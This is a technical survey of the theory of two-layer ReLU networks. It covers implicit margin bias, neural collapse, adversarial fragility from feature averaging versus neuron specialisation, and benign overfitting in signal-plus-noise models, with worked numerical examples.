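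Training finds the boundary 2x₁ + x₂ = 0, but the maximum-margin line for the dataset is 3x₁ + 2x₂ = 0. The nearest training example is 1.79 from the first line and 1.94 from the second. Training selects the first function because a ReLU network needs two opposite neurons to represent a linear function, which increases the weight norm. Scaled so that every yᵢf(xᵢ) is at least 1, the maximum-margin linear function needs a half squared norm of about 1.03, compared with 0.80 for the function that training finds. Maximising the margin relative to the network's weight norm therefore doesn't always maximise the distance from the boundary to the nearest example. The two classifiers disagree on the new input (−5, 9), and the four training points don't determine which is right.

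### Neural collapse from actual inputs

The last-layer features of an input are the outputs of the neurons just before the final weighted sum. Researchers have observed a pattern called neural collapse in deep classifiers trained well past fitting the data. In this pattern, the features of all training examples in a class converge to a single point, the class means spread as far apart as possible, and the final weights line up with those means.

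Most earlier theory explained this with "unconstrained features" models, which treat the feature vectors as variables the optimiser can set freely. The best arrangement is then collapsed, but the inputs don't appear in the problem. The models therefore can't explain how the inputs affect the collapse, or why a network whose features depend on its inputs would reach it. Much of this work also describes the minima of the loss without showing that training finds them.

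Min and colleagues proved that gradient flow from small weights produces a form of neural collapse in two-layer ReLU networks on orthogonally separable data, without weight decay or very large width. In the four-point example with one surviving neuron per class, the features are (p, 0) for both positive inputs and (0, q) for both negative ones, with p and q positive. The class directions are orthogonal because each neuron responds to only one class. If we add the input (4, 4) to the positive class, its feature vector is about (2.7p, 0), which is farther along the same line. Each class therefore collapses to a line rather than a point, because a single hidden layer can remove only some of the differences between inputs. Rescaling every feature vector to the same length would collapse each class to a point.

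With more than two classes, the proof needs stronger assumptions. Every neuron must start fairly well aligned with one class, and the classes must be further apart. For example, if three classes have inputs of equal length and the cosines between classes are −0.4, the cosines within a class would have to exceed 0.91. Min and colleagues believe the separation condition is unnecessary in practice. They trained a network on the handwritten digits 0, 1 and 2, which approximately satisfy orthogonal separability after subtracting the average image. A three-dimensional approximation of the trained features had a relative error of about 0.2%, compared with about 61% for the images themselves.

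The theorem describes the features of training examples. If a new input has a positive inner product with only one of the two neurons, its features lie on that neuron's line. The input (−5, 9) activates both neurons, so its features lie on neither line.

### Nearly orthogonal examples and the choice of activation

The results so far rely on examples in the same class being similar. If all the examples are nearly orthogonal and the labels are arbitrary, training still reaches zero loss, but the direction of the weights depends on the activation function. A leaky ReLU neuron outputs φ(z) = max(z, γz), where z = w·x and γ is a slope between 0 and 1.

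In *Implicit Bias in Leaky ReLU Networks Trained on High-Dimensional Data*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2022) trained only the first layer and fixed the output weights at two values, one positive and one negative. They proved that, in the limit, gradient flow makes all neurons with the same output weight identical, so the first-layer weight matrix has rank at most two. This limit has the largest normalised margin that the network can achieve.

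It also has a linear decision boundary. Let v be the weight vector that the positive neurons share and u the one that the negative neurons share, and suppose the two groups are equally large. The output then has the same sign as φ(v·x) − φ(u·x). Since φ is increasing, this is positive exactly when v·x exceeds u·x, so the boundary is linear. The boundary is also linear when the groups are unequal. When they are equal, the linear rule has at least (1 + γ)/2 of the best possible linear margin, or 75% for a slope of γ = 0.5.

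The theorem requires inputs that are very close to orthogonal. With 100 inputs of equal length and a slope of 0.5, the cosine between any two inputs must be at most about 0.0004 in absolute value. Random inputs typically have cosines this small only in about 6 million dimensions or more. The condition is only sufficient, so the same behaviour may well occur without it.

The weight vectors of ReLU neurons don't all align along one line. Kou, Chen and Gu (2023), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Two-layer ReLU and Leaky ReLU Networks*, compare ReLU with leaky ReLU using the stable rank, a smoother version of rank that is 1 if all the weight vectors lie along one line and k if they are k orthogonal vectors of equal length. For leaky ReLU, the stable rank of each group of neurons converges to 1. For ReLU, they prove only that it stays below some constant, though for fully orthogonal examples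 they show that it approaches about 2.

The difference comes from positive neurons that start out inactive on a positive example. With leaky ReLU, the slope γ means that the example still updates such a neuron until it becomes active. After a limited time, every positive neuron is active on every positive example and on no negative one, so all the positive neurons receive identical updates. The differences between them then stop growing while their lengths increase as log t, where t is the number of steps, so their directions converge. The stable rank approaches 1 slowly, at a rate of 1/log t.

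With ReLU and orthogonal examples, a neuron that starts out inactive on an example stays inactive on it. Each positive neuron therefore ends up as roughly the sum of the positive examples on which it started out active, a random half of them. Two such neurons share about a quarter of the positive examples, so the cosine between them is about 1/2 and the angle about 60 degrees. The positive neurons' common direction accounts for about half of their total squared length, so the stable rank is about 2. For nearly orthogonal data, Kou and colleagues leave open whether the pattern of active neurons ever settles completely.

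The data-dependent choice of examples also matters in regression. In *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent*, Lai, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied networks of one or two ReLU neurons trained on high-dimensional random inputs with squared error. They found that gradient descent ends close to the minimum-norm solution but not exactly at it. If every input coordinate has variance 1, the distance is of order √(n/d). Their theorem requires d to be at least of order n², so the distance is at most of order 1/√n.

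### Large margins and test error

For both activations, all training examples end with the same normalised margin, including mislabelled ones. Maximum margins and low rank therefore aren't by themselves evidence that a network has learned a real pattern.

The size of the margin is more informative. Suppose a linear classifier has margin M on n training examples of length at most R. Standard bounds then limit its test error to about R/(M√n), ignoring constants and logarithms. If the inputs are orthonormal, the largest margin is 1/√n whatever the labels are, so the bound is about 1 and gives no information. If every input has length 1 and contains a class pattern that guarantees a margin of 1/2, the bound is 2/√n, or 0.02 for 10,000 examples. The evidence for networks is mixed. Lyu and colleagues cite an empirical study that found a relationship between the normalised margin and generalisation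 when it measured weights by their sum of squares, but not when it used the spectral norm, which measures how much a weight matrix can stretch a vector.

A small margin doesn't imply a high test error either. Frei and colleagues consider inputs of the form yμ plus Gaussian noise, where y is the label and μ is a fixed pattern. The best classifier for this data is linear, so a bias towards linear classifiers helps. Suppose there are 100 examples in ten billion dimensions, with a pattern of length 1,000 and noise of length about 100,000. The inputs are nearly orthogonal, and the margin bound for the classifier that adds up the inputs, each multiplied by its label, is again about 1. But adding up the examples reinforces the pattern while the noise mostly cancels, so a typical new input lands about 100 standard deviations on the correct side of the boundary.

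The same bias fails on "XOR" data, which have four clusters. Those centred at μ₁ and −μ₁ have label +1, and those centred at μ₂ and −μ₂ have label −1, where μ₁ and μ₂ are orthogonal and equally long. A linear rule through the origin gives opposite labels to x and −x, which should have the same label, so it is right exactly half the time. With enough dimensions, the training examples are still nearly orthogonal, and the theorem of Frei and colleagues applies. The leaky ReLU network fits every training example, reaches the largest possible normalised margin and has rank at most two, but its test error in the limit is 50%.

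ReLU networks can do much better on these data. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023) proved in *Benign Overfitting and Grokking in ReLU Networks for XOR Cluster Data* that after one step of gradient descent the network fits all the training labels, including a small share of wrong ones, but is close to a linear classifier with a test error near 50%. Later its neurons align with the four cluster centres, and the test error falls almost to zero. A ReLU neuron aligned with μ₁ outputs zero on the cluster at −μ₁, so another positive neuron can respond to that cluster separately. This separation is impossible in the leaky ReLU network once its positive neurons merge. The comparison isn't exact, because Xu and colleagues' guarantee covers only the first √n steps, whereas the leaky network's 50% error applies to infinite training time. A leaky network might also generalise for a while before its neurons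 merge.

On XOR, training fails to find the correct rule, although a leaky ReLU network with four neurons can represent it. Some other non-linear rules can't be represented by any two-layer network without offsets. *When Are Bias-Free ReLU Networks Effectively Linear Networks?* (2024) proves that such networks can't express non-linear odd functions, where odd means that f(−x) = −f(x). The proof writes the activation as a linear function plus an absolute value. The absolute values cancel in f(x) − f(−x), which leaves a linear function. A network that gives opposite labels to x and −x for every input must therefore have a linear decision boundary, even if the true boundary is curved.

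Low rank can also make little difference to test error. Frei and colleagues trained two-layer ReLU networks with 512 neurons on CIFAR-10, whose images are far from orthogonal. The stable rank never fell below 74 with a standard initialisation, but it dropped to 3.25 when the starting weights were 50 times smaller. The two networks had essentially the same training and test accuracies.

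## When neurons specialise in one feature and when they average several

A class can contain distinct subgroups, such as the digits 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 in a class of even digits. The cluster model represents these subgroups as clusters with orthogonal centres. A network can learn the class with specialised neurons, each aligned with the centre of one cluster. Alternatively, all the neurons for the class can align with the sum of its centres, which researchers call feature averaging because the sum and the average point in the same direction. Both kinds of network can classify nearly all test inputs correctly, so ordinary test error doesn't distinguish them, but they respond differently to slightly altered inputs.

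### Why averaging is fragile

Take 100 clusters, 50 in each class, whose centres are orthogonal and have length 100 in 10,000 dimensions. The averaging network computes

f(x) = max(0, s₊·x) − max(0, s₋·x),

where s₊ is the sum of the positive centres and s₋ the sum of the negative ones. If x is the centre of a positive cluster, s₊·x is 10,000, because the other centres contribute nothing, and s₋·x is 0. Noise of standard deviation 1 in every coordinate changes each of these two numbers by only about 700, so the network classifies noisy inputs correctly too.

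Subtracting a hundredth of every positive centre from x and adding a hundredth of every negative centre changes the inner product with each centre by only 100, but the network adds these changes up. The first number falls by 50 × 100, to 5,000, and the second rises to 5,000. The output is then zero, and any larger step in the same direction flips the predicted label. The change to x is a sum of 100 orthogonal vectors of length 1, so its length is 10, whereas the nearest centre of the other class is 141 away.

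For k centres of length √d, let s = s₊ − s₋ be the signed sum. Its length is √(kd), by Pythagoras. Moving x a distance t against s lowers the difference s₊·x − s₋·x from d to d − t√(kd), which reaches zero at

t = d/√(kd) = √(d/k).

The perturbation needed therefore shrinks as the number of clusters grows, although the clusters stay equally far apart.

A network of specialised neurons can avoid this. Frei and colleagues construct one with a neuron for each cluster and a threshold that keeps the neuron silent on the others:

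f(x) = Σ yⱼ·max(0, 4μⱼ·x/d − 2),

where μⱼ is the centre of cluster j and yⱼ its label. At the centre of a positive cluster, that cluster's neuron outputs 2 and the rest output 0. The perturbation of length 10 lowers the 2 to 1.96 and leaves every other neuron below its threshold. To flip the label, one has to move about halfway to a centre of the other class, a distance of √(d/2), or 71 in the example. For noisy clusters, Frei and colleagues prove a weaker constant: when d is large, flipping the label of almost any input takes a perturbation longer than √d/8.

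No classifier can reliably withstand perturbations much longer than √(d/2). Min and Vidal (2025) show in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* that perturbations of this length can make any classifier wrong on at least half the inputs when the classes have equal numbers of clusters. In high dimension, two noisy clusters with opposite labels lie close to two parallel hyperplanes that are √(2d) apart, so any boundary between them is within half that distance of many inputs. The most accurate classifier on clean data, which is almost the same as labelling each input by its nearest cluster centre, comes close to this limit.

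Robust classifiers can also exist without orthogonality. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026) derives conditions for a robust classifier to exist when each class is a general Gaussian cluster, based on the clusters' centres, shapes and separation. Even when such a classifier exists, training may still produce a fragile one.

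### Training arrives at the fragile solution

Frei and colleagues proved that, for two-layer ReLU networks trained on nearly orthogonal clusters, every KKT point of the margin problem has small test error. This includes every network that gradient flow can converge to. However, if each class contains at least a fixed share of the clusters, a perturbation of order √(d/k) flips the predicted label of nearly every test input at each of these KKT points.

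The perturbation is a multiple of the signed sum s, subtracted from positive inputs and added to negative ones. Apart from this sign, it is the same for every input and for every network that training might reach. This matches two observations about adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause an error. One perturbation often works on many images, and perturbations designed for one network often cause errors in another. The theorem holds for any number of neurons, so widening the network doesn't prevent the attack. A simple nearest-neighbour rule would be more robust. For tight clusters, it classifies clean inputs just as well and tolerates perturbations of order √d.

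*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) had proved a similar result for perturbations of the training points when the examples are nearly orthogonal. Frei and colleagues extended it to test inputs by requiring only the cluster centres to be nearly orthogonal. In their proof, each weight vector at a KKT point is a weighted sum of training inputs, and the total weights on different clusters are of the same order. The network therefore responds to changes along all k centres, but this doesn't determine whether an individual neuron specialises in one centre or averages several.

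Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, conjectured that with small initialisation the neurons align with the sum of their class's cluster centres, s₊ or s₋. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, proved this for networks whose output weights stay fixed. In their data model, the cluster centres are exactly orthogonal and have length √d, and the noise has standard deviation 1 in each coordinate. After a finite number of gradient descent steps, all the positive neurons are close to the same multiple of s₊, and all the negative neurons are close to the same multiple of s₋. The network then classifies almost every clean input correctly, but a perturbation of order √(d/k) makes it misclassify almost every input. The proof needs a dimension of order k¹⁰ and a training set of order k⁷, though Li and colleagues say weaker requirements may suffice.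 They observed the same averaging with ten clusters, 3,072 dimensions and 1,000 examples.

Neurons average features here because an active example pulls a ReLU neuron just as strongly whatever its angle to the neuron's weight vector. With noise this large, a random neuron starts out active on some examples of every cluster. If the neuron is positive, the active examples in each positive cluster soon make it active on the rest of that cluster, as in orthogonally separable data. All the positive clusters then pull it towards their sum.

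### Labels that name the cluster

More detailed labels can prevent averaging. Li and colleagues also trained a network to predict which cluster an input came from. It has k outputs, each with a few neurons of its own, and converts them into probabilities. Every probability starts at about 1/k, so an example from cluster j pulls the active neurons of output j towards itself with strength about 1 − 1/k and pushes those of each other output away with strength about 1/k. They prove that each neuron aligns with its own cluster's centre. Adding the probabilities within each class then gives a two-class classifier that tolerates perturbations of order √d.

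The robustness depends on gradient descent selecting the specialised solution, because other solutions also fit the cluster labels. Suppose the neuron for output j instead points along μⱼ plus the sum of all the centres in its class. On an input at μⱼ, output j is 2d, the other outputs in the class are d, and those in the other class are zero. The network identifies the cluster correctly with almost no loss, yet a perturbation of order √(d/k) still flips the class.

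In experiments on real images, Li and colleagues split the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five and retrained the last two layers of a network already trained on CIFAR-10. With two labels, the neurons aligned about equally with the average features of all five classes in their group. With ten labels, they aligned mainly with one class each. Li and colleagues also trained whole networks from scratch on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, using handwritten digits divided into odd and even. As the perturbations grew, the networks trained with ten labels kept a higher two-class accuracy than those trained with two. The theorem doesn't cover these deeper networks, and their inputs are not orthogonal clusters.

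### A steeper activation function

Training can also produce specialised neurons from two-class labels if the activation function changes. In 2024, Min and Vidal proposed a "polynomial ReLU", which outputs

max(0, w·x)ᵖ / ‖w‖ᵖ⁻¹.

For an input of length 1, this is the ordinary ReLU output multiplied by the (p − 1)th power of the cosine between w and x. The neuron therefore responds much less to inputs at a wide angle to w.

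The effect on training is easiest to see when every input is exactly a cluster centre of length 1. Early on, a positive neuron that is active only on positive centres grows at a rate proportional to the sum of the pth powers of its cosines with them, and it turns in the direction that increases this sum. If it points equally at m centres, each cosine is 1/√m, so the sum is

m × (1/√m)ᵖ = m^(1−p/2).

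A neuron aligned with a single centre has a sum of 1. With nine clusters, the average direction gives a sum of 3 for an ordinary ReLU (p = 1), 1 for p = 2 and 1/3 for p = 3. An ordinary ReLU neuron therefore grows fastest along the average, and a cubic ReLU neuron along a single centre.

Min and Vidal's 2024 theorem covers this early phase, with training inputs exactly on the centres. Their 2025 paper extends the proof to the whole of training and to noisy clusters. Min and Vidal assume orthonormal centres, squared-error loss and small, balanced starting weights. When p exceeds 2 and the clusters are tight enough, gradient flow reaches a classifier whose robustness is close to the best possible. In their experiment with 12 positive and 8 negative clusters in 2,000 dimensions, the network with p = 3 came close to this limit. An ordinary two-layer ReLU network, a four-layer one, a tanh network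 and a linear classifier all remained fragile, so adding depth or changing the activation function does not by itself ensure robustness.

The results on images are harder to interpret. When Min and Vidal trained networks to tell odd from even MNIST digits, a larger p made the networks more robust, but the neurons did not align with individual digits. Min and Vidal suggest that the networks were more robust because a polynomial ReLU keeps the features of different inputs more distinct. However, p cannot usefully be increased without limit, because as it grows, the response to almost every input shrinks towards zero, and so does the gradient.

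### Targets that depend on the cluster

In all these classification problems, the clusters in a class share a label, so a network can merge them without making errors on clean data. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues, 2026) studies regression problems in which merging would cause errors. Each cluster c has a centre μ_c and its own predictive direction v_c, and the target is a function of x·v_c plus a little noise. A direction that determines the target in one cluster is irrelevant in the others, so the network has to identify the cluster without cluster labels and apply the right function.

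The main experiment by Abedsoltan and colleagues has 25 clusters in 60 dimensions. The centres lie along the first 25 coordinate axes and the predictive directions along the next 25. The last ten coordinates are irrelevant. The noise has standard deviation 0.125 in the first 25 coordinates, which keeps the clusters well apart, and 1 in the rest. The target is a quadratic, cubic, sine or tanh function, depending on the cluster. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 4,096 neurons on 500,000 examples, starting from small weights. They analysed only the "active" neurons, the smallest set that accounts for 99.9% of the total weight importance.

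They measured two properties:

- The specialisation score is the fraction of a weight vector's length that lies in the plane spanned by μ_c and v_c, for the cluster where this is largest. They call a neuron specialised if the score is at least 0.9.
- The monosemanticity score is the share of a neuron's total squared activation that comes from its own cluster, with every cluster counted equally. A neuron that responds equally to all 25 clusters scores 0.04.

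A neuron can have a high specialisation score and a low monosemanticity score. If its weight vector points exactly along v_c, its specialisation score is 1. But the coordinate along v_c varies equally in all 25 clusters, so the neuron responds to all of them and its monosemanticity score is 0.04. To respond mainly to cluster c, the neuron also needs a component along μ_c, usually with a suitable threshold.

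The networks used four activation functions: ReLU, GELU, ReGLU and SwiGLU. GELU is a smooth relative of ReLU. ReGLU and SwiGLU are gated, meaning that each neuron passes one linear function of the input through a ReLU or a smooth counterpart, then multiplies the result by a second linear function of the input. A gated neuron counts as specialised only if both its weight vectors align with the same cluster. The table also includes a second experiment, with 50 clusters whose centres and predictive directions are not orthogonal.

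| Activation | Specialised neurons, 25 orthogonal clusters | Mean monosemanticity of these | Specialised neurons, 50 non-orthogonal clusters | Mean monosemanticity of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 15.7% of 3,879 active | 0.654 | 22.2% of 3,332 active | 0.969 |
| GELU | 77.7% of 431 active | 0.442 | 74.6% of 502 active | 0.660 |
| ReGLU | 44.3% of 406 active | 0.945 | 75.3% of 399 active | 0.985 |
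| SwiGLU | 57.7% of 249 active | 0.665 | 39.9% of 692 active | 0.655 |

Chance alone would produce almost no specialisation at this level. When Abedsoltan and colleagues randomised the directions of the learned weights within each block of coordinates, almost no neuron reached a score of 0.9. The percentages are hard to compare across activations because the number of active neurons varies so much. In the first experiment, the ReLU network has the lowest percentage of specialised neurons but the largest number, about 610 compared with about 335 for GELU. In both experiments, ReLU neurons are more monosemantic than GELU neurons, and ReGLU neurons are more monosemantic than SwiGLU neurons. This is consistent with ReLU outputting exactly zero for negative inputs, which the smooth functions don't do.

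Neither score predicts which activation gives the most accurate network. In the first experiment, GELU had the largest share of specialised neurons and ReGLU had the highest monosemanticity, but SwiGLU had the lowest test error, 0.005. ReLU had the highest test error, 0.054.

### What the proofs cover, and what experiments add

Abedsoltan and colleagues prove that neurons specialise when the centres and predictive directions are all orthonormal. Their data has k clusters in 2k dimensions, with enough noise for the clusters to overlap, and the target is the same cubic function of x·v_c in every cluster. If the starting weights are small enough, each neuron of a two-layer ReLU network turns towards the plane of a single cluster. The cluster depends on the neuron's random starting direction, and every cluster is equally likely. With k·ln(k/η) neurons, every cluster gets at least one with probability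 at least 1 − η. For 25 clusters and a probability of 99%, this is 196 neurons.

The cubic target has much the same effect as Min and Vidal's cubic activation. Early in training, each neuron turns to increase its correlation with the target. This correlation is a sum of cubic terms, one per cluster, and is largest when the neuron concentrates on a single cluster. A target with a linear part would instead favour a sum of predictive directions at this stage. The theorem doesn't explain the experiments with sine and tanh targets, which have linear parts. It also applies only to early alignment, while the network's output is still close to zero, and doesn't guarantee monosemanticity.

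A second theorem shows how specialisation can reduce the amount of data needed. It compares a two-layer ReLU network with ordinary kernel methods and the Recursive Feature Machine, a kernel method that learns one linear transformation of the inputs and applies it everywhere. The set-up keeps the orthogonal directions, but the first k coordinates now identify the cluster exactly, and the target is a bounded function without abrupt jumps. As k grows, the network's test error goes to zero with on the order of k⁷ examples. The kernel methods' error does not go to zero if the number of examples grows only as a fixed power of k, even if the Recursive Feature Machine is given the ideal transformation in advance. Averaged over the clusters, all k predictive directions matter equally, so a single transformation can't favour the right one for each cluster.

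This theorem applies to the network with the lowest training error under a limit on the size of its weights, but it doesn't show that gradient descent finds that network. The experiments suggest that trained networks do gain an advantage. With one or two clusters, the Recursive Feature Machine performed about as well as the networks. With 10 or 50 clusters, the networks had lower errors, and with enough data their errors came closer to those of a version of the method that was given each input's true cluster.

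For these regression problems, the only evidence that neurons specialise without orthogonality is experimental. In the second experiment, the 50 centres lie in a 20-dimensional space, so they can't all be orthogonal, and the same is true of the 50 predictive directions. A large share of the neurons still specialised. It may have helped that Abedsoltan and colleagues spread the centres as far apart as they could and kept the space of centres orthogonal to the space of predictive directions. The higher monosemanticity of the ReLU network isn't evidence that removing orthogonality helps, because the number of clusters and the dimension changed too.

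Correlation can make averaging stable in a related problem. In *Learning Gaussian Multi-Index Models with Gradient Flow*, Simsek, Bendjeddou and Hsu (2025) analysed networks that learn a target made of k neurons with different directions, where every pair of directions has the same inner product β. They prove that the average direction is a saddle point when β is below c/(c + k), so neurons can escape it and find individual directions. When β is above this threshold, the average direction is a minimum and attracts neurons. If c stays fixed, the threshold falls roughly as 1/k, so with many directions even a small correlation makes averaging stable. The result uses a correlation loss instead of the squared error, so it doesn't apply directly to the regression experiments.

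Specialisation also doesn't always matter much for the training loss. *A "feature ODE" describing the learning behavior of shallow MLPs* (Turnbull, Ottlik and Simon, 2026) models training with a few equations that don't represent individual neurons. On one simple two-step target, the equations predicted the loss of a real network well even though its neurons had clearly specialised. On other targets, specialisation mattered more and the predictions were less accurate.

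### Networks with a built-in router

Mixture-of-experts models are designed to specialise. They contain several subnetworks, called experts, and a router that selects which expert processes each input. In their review of this work, Abedsoltan and colleagues report that a router can learn the cluster centres and divide a clustered classification problem into simpler ones for the experts. In an ordinary network, a single specialised neuron has to do the work of both router and expert. The part of its weight vector along μ_c helps identify the cluster, and the part along v_c helps predict the target. A gated neuron is more like an expert with its own router, because one of its two factors can switch it off.

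Abedsoltan and colleagues tested whether an ordinary ReLU network learns the information a router would need. They grouped the inputs by how much each neuron contributed to the output, using the true number of clusters but not the true assignments. They then fitted a separate Recursive Feature Machine to each group. These machines consistently outperformed a single machine fitted to all the data, and did nearly as well as machines fitted to the true clusters.

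Kawata and colleagues (2025), whose result the review also describes, analysed a similar regression problem in which each cluster has a different predictive direction. They proved that, under their assumptions, training a mixture-of-experts model finds the clusters, while training an ordinary network with comparable resources does not. This doesn't contradict the k⁷ theorem, which isn't about gradient descent, but it means a router might provide a real advantage in training.

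### How the scale of the weights selects a neuron

All the proofs of averaging and specialisation during training assume small starting weights. The balance between a neuron's input and output weights also matters. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's output weight a by 10 and dividing its input weight vector w by 10 leaves its contribution to the network unchanged but changes how the neuron learns. The vector w turns at a speed proportional to |a|/‖w‖, so it turns quickly when the output weight is large and w is short.

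*Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (Wang, 2026) shows that the balance between neurons' input and output weights can control which neuron learns a feature. The target is a single ReLU neuron, the inputs are Gaussian, and the student network has several neurons with the same starting direction and the same contribution. If they also have the same balance of weights, they all learn the target direction and share it equally. Suppose instead that one neuron's output weight is much larger than its input vector, and the rest have the opposite imbalance. Wang proves that, if the imbalance is large enough and the starting direction is within 60 degrees of the target, this neuron learns the feature alone and the other neurons' contributions fall to zero. The two networks compute the same function at the start of training and converge to the same function.

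In an example with eight neurons, Wang sets the difference between a² and ‖w‖² to 32 for the selected neuron and −32 for the others. The selected neuron has an output weight a of about 5.7 and an input vector w of length 0.022, and these values are swapped for the others. At the start, the selected neuron's input vector turns about 65,000 times as fast as theirs. The selected neuron removes most of the error that would have turned the others before they can turn noticeably. Theorems that assume balanced weights exclude this effect.

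Wang's proof concerns one feature rather than a set of clusters, though in experiments with two competing features the scale also changed which neurons learned which feature. The balance of the weights therefore affects which neurons learn a feature and how many share it. Whether neurons separate the clusters at all depends more on the task and the activation function. In the orthogonal model, with two-class labels and small initialisation, ordinary ReLU neurons average the clusters' directions. Neurons can turn towards a single cluster's direction when the training labels are cluster labels, the activation is a polynomial ReLU with p above 2, or each cluster has its own cubic target.

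## Signal plus noise: when memorising the training set harms generalisation

In the cluster model, averaging and specialised networks both respond to patterns that recur in new inputs. A network can also fit its training set by memorising the random part of each example, which never recurs. Cao and colleagues worked out when a network in their patch model learns the recurring pattern and when it memorises the noise.

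### The patch model and its network

Each input in this model has two patches, x₁ and x₂, with d coordinates each. One patch, chosen at random, holds the signal yμ, where the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The other holds a noise vector ξ, which has standard deviation σ in every direction orthogonal to μ and no component along μ. The length of ξ is therefore about σ√d, and the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is ‖μ‖/(σ√d). The noise has the same distribution in both classes, so it carries no information about the label.

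The network is a two-layer convolutional network, which means that each neuron applies the same weight vector to both patches and adds the results. The position of the signal therefore makes no difference. With m positive and m negative neurons, the output is

f(x) = (1/m)·Σ₊ [φ(w·x₁) + φ(w·x₂)] − (1/m)·Σ₋ [φ(w·x₁) + φ(w·x₂)],

where Σ₊ and Σ₋ run over the positive and negative neurons. Cao and colleagues use the activation φ(z) = max(0, z)^q with a power q above 2. Gradient descent on the logistic loss trains only the weight vectors, whose coordinates start as random numbers with a small standard deviation s.

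### Splitting a weight vector into signal and noise

Each gradient step adds a multiple of μ and a multiple of each training noise vector ξ₁, …, ξₙ to a neuron's weight vector, and nothing else. After any number of steps, the weight vector of a positive neuron is therefore

w = w₀ + γ·μ/‖μ‖² + ρ₁·ξ₁/‖ξ₁‖² + … + ρₙ·ξₙ/‖ξₙ‖²,

where w₀ is its starting value. (For a negative neuron, the γ term has a minus sign.) Dividing by the squared lengths makes the coefficients easy to interpret. The signal coefficient γ is the amount by which training has raised w·μ, and the noise coefficient ρᵢ is approximately the amount by which it has raised w·ξᵢ.

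Let gᵢ = 1/(1 + exp(yᵢf(xᵢ))). This factor measures how strongly example i still affects the weights. It is 1/2 when the output is zero and approaches 0 as the network fits the example. A gradient step of size η changes the coefficients of a positive neuron as follows:

- γ increases by (η/nm)·‖μ‖²·Σ gᵢφ′(w·yᵢμ), where the sum runs over all n examples.
- ρᵢ increases by (η/nm)·‖ξᵢ‖²·gᵢφ′(w·ξᵢ) if yᵢ = +1, and decreases by the same amount if yᵢ = −1.

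Every example whose signal patch activates the neuron adds to γ, but only example i changes ρᵢ, so the signal has an advantage that grows with n. The noise has an advantage in length, since ‖ξᵢ‖² is usually much larger than ‖μ‖².

### Which coefficient grows first

Suppose q is 3 and the signal is a tenth as long as the noise. For equal responses, a single example then changes its noise coefficient 100 times as much as it changes γ. But w₀·ξᵢ is typically about ten times as large as w₀·μ, and at this q a response ten times as large also grows ten times as fast in relative terms. Multiplying the two factors gives the noise an advantage of about 1,000, so the signal needs about 1,000 examples to grow as quickly.

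For any q above 2, a response z that grows at the rate c·z^(q−1) from a small value z₀ reaches ordinary size after a time proportional to 1/(c·z₀^(q−2)). For the signal, c is proportional to ‖μ‖² and z₀ is about s‖μ‖. For the noise of one example, c is proportional to σ²d/n and z₀ is about sσ√d. The starting scale s cancels from the ratio of the two times:

(time to memorise the noise) / (time to learn the signal) ≈ n·SNR^q.

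Cao and colleagues prove that this ratio, n·SNR^q, determines the outcome except in a narrow band around 1, whose width depends on logarithmic factors. Above the band, γ reaches a constant size in some neurons of each sign while the noise coefficients stay tiny. Gradient descent can then reduce the training loss to any chosen ε, with a test loss of at most 6ε + exp(−n²). Below the band, the noise coefficients grow first. The training loss again falls to ε, but the test loss stays above a positive constant. Once the network has fitted the examples through their noise, every gᵢ is close to zero, so γ almost stops growing and stays smaller than the noise coefficients.

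The proof needs a very high dimension. For q = 3, d must be at least of order m⁴n⁴, which is 10¹² for 100 examples and 10 neurons of each sign, even without the logarithmic factors.

### ReLU networks memorise on both sides of the threshold

In the favourable case of Cao and colleagues, the network fits the training set through the signal and hardly memorises anything. This is possible because every training label is correct. *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks* (Kou, Chen and colleagues, 2023) flips each label with probability p. A network can fit a mislabelled example only through the example's noise patch, because the signal patch indicates the opposite label. Kou and colleagues also use the ordinary ReLU and let the noise vary along μ, so signal and noise are no longer exactly orthogonal.

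An active ReLU neuron has a slope of 1 whatever the size of its response, so larger responses no longer grow faster. Each active example adds to the signal coefficient γ and to its own noise coefficient in a ratio of ‖μ‖² to about σ²d. Kou and colleagues prove that γ therefore stays within constant factors of SNR² times the sum of the positive noise coefficients throughout training.

This fixed proportion explains the threshold for test error. Take n = 100, d = 10,000 and σ = 1, so the noise has length 100, and let the signal have length 3.16. SNR² is then 0.001. Suppose training has raised each noise coefficient to about 1. Ignoring constant factors, the neuron's responses are:

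- about 1 to the noise patch of a training example, which is enough to fit its label;
- about 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 to the signal patch of any example, old or new;
- a random number of typical size 0.1 to the noise patch of a new example. The memorised part of the weight vector is a sum of 100 nearly orthogonal vectors of length 0.01, so its length is √100 × 0.01 = 0.1.

On a new example, the signal and the accidental response to noise are equally strong. A signal about 3% as long as the noise is therefore at the threshold. If its length were 10, the response to the signal would be 1, and the network would classify nearly all new examples correctly. If its length were 1, the response would be 0.01 and the noise would drown it out. In general, the two responses are n‖μ‖²/(σ²d) and √(n/d), which are equal when

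n‖μ‖⁴ = σ⁴d.

The theorem of Kou and colleagues has the same form. When n‖μ‖⁴ is at least a constant times σ⁴d, the test error is at most p + exp(−n‖μ‖⁴/(Cσ⁴d)), where C is another constant. The lowest possible error is p, because some test labels are flipped too. When n‖μ‖⁴ is less than a smaller constant times σ⁴d, the test error is at least p + 0.1. The proof doesn't give values for the constants, so the figure of 3% is only a rough guide. The theorem also requires d to exceed both n² and n‖μ‖²/σ² by constant and logarithmic factors. In the example, n² is already 10,000, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply.

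Requiring d to exceed n‖μ‖²/σ² keeps n·SNR² small, so the network responds less to the signal than to memorised noise on every training example. It therefore fits the training set mainly by memorising, whether or not it generalises. Above the generalisation threshold, the memorised noise has too little effect on new inputs to change many predictions.

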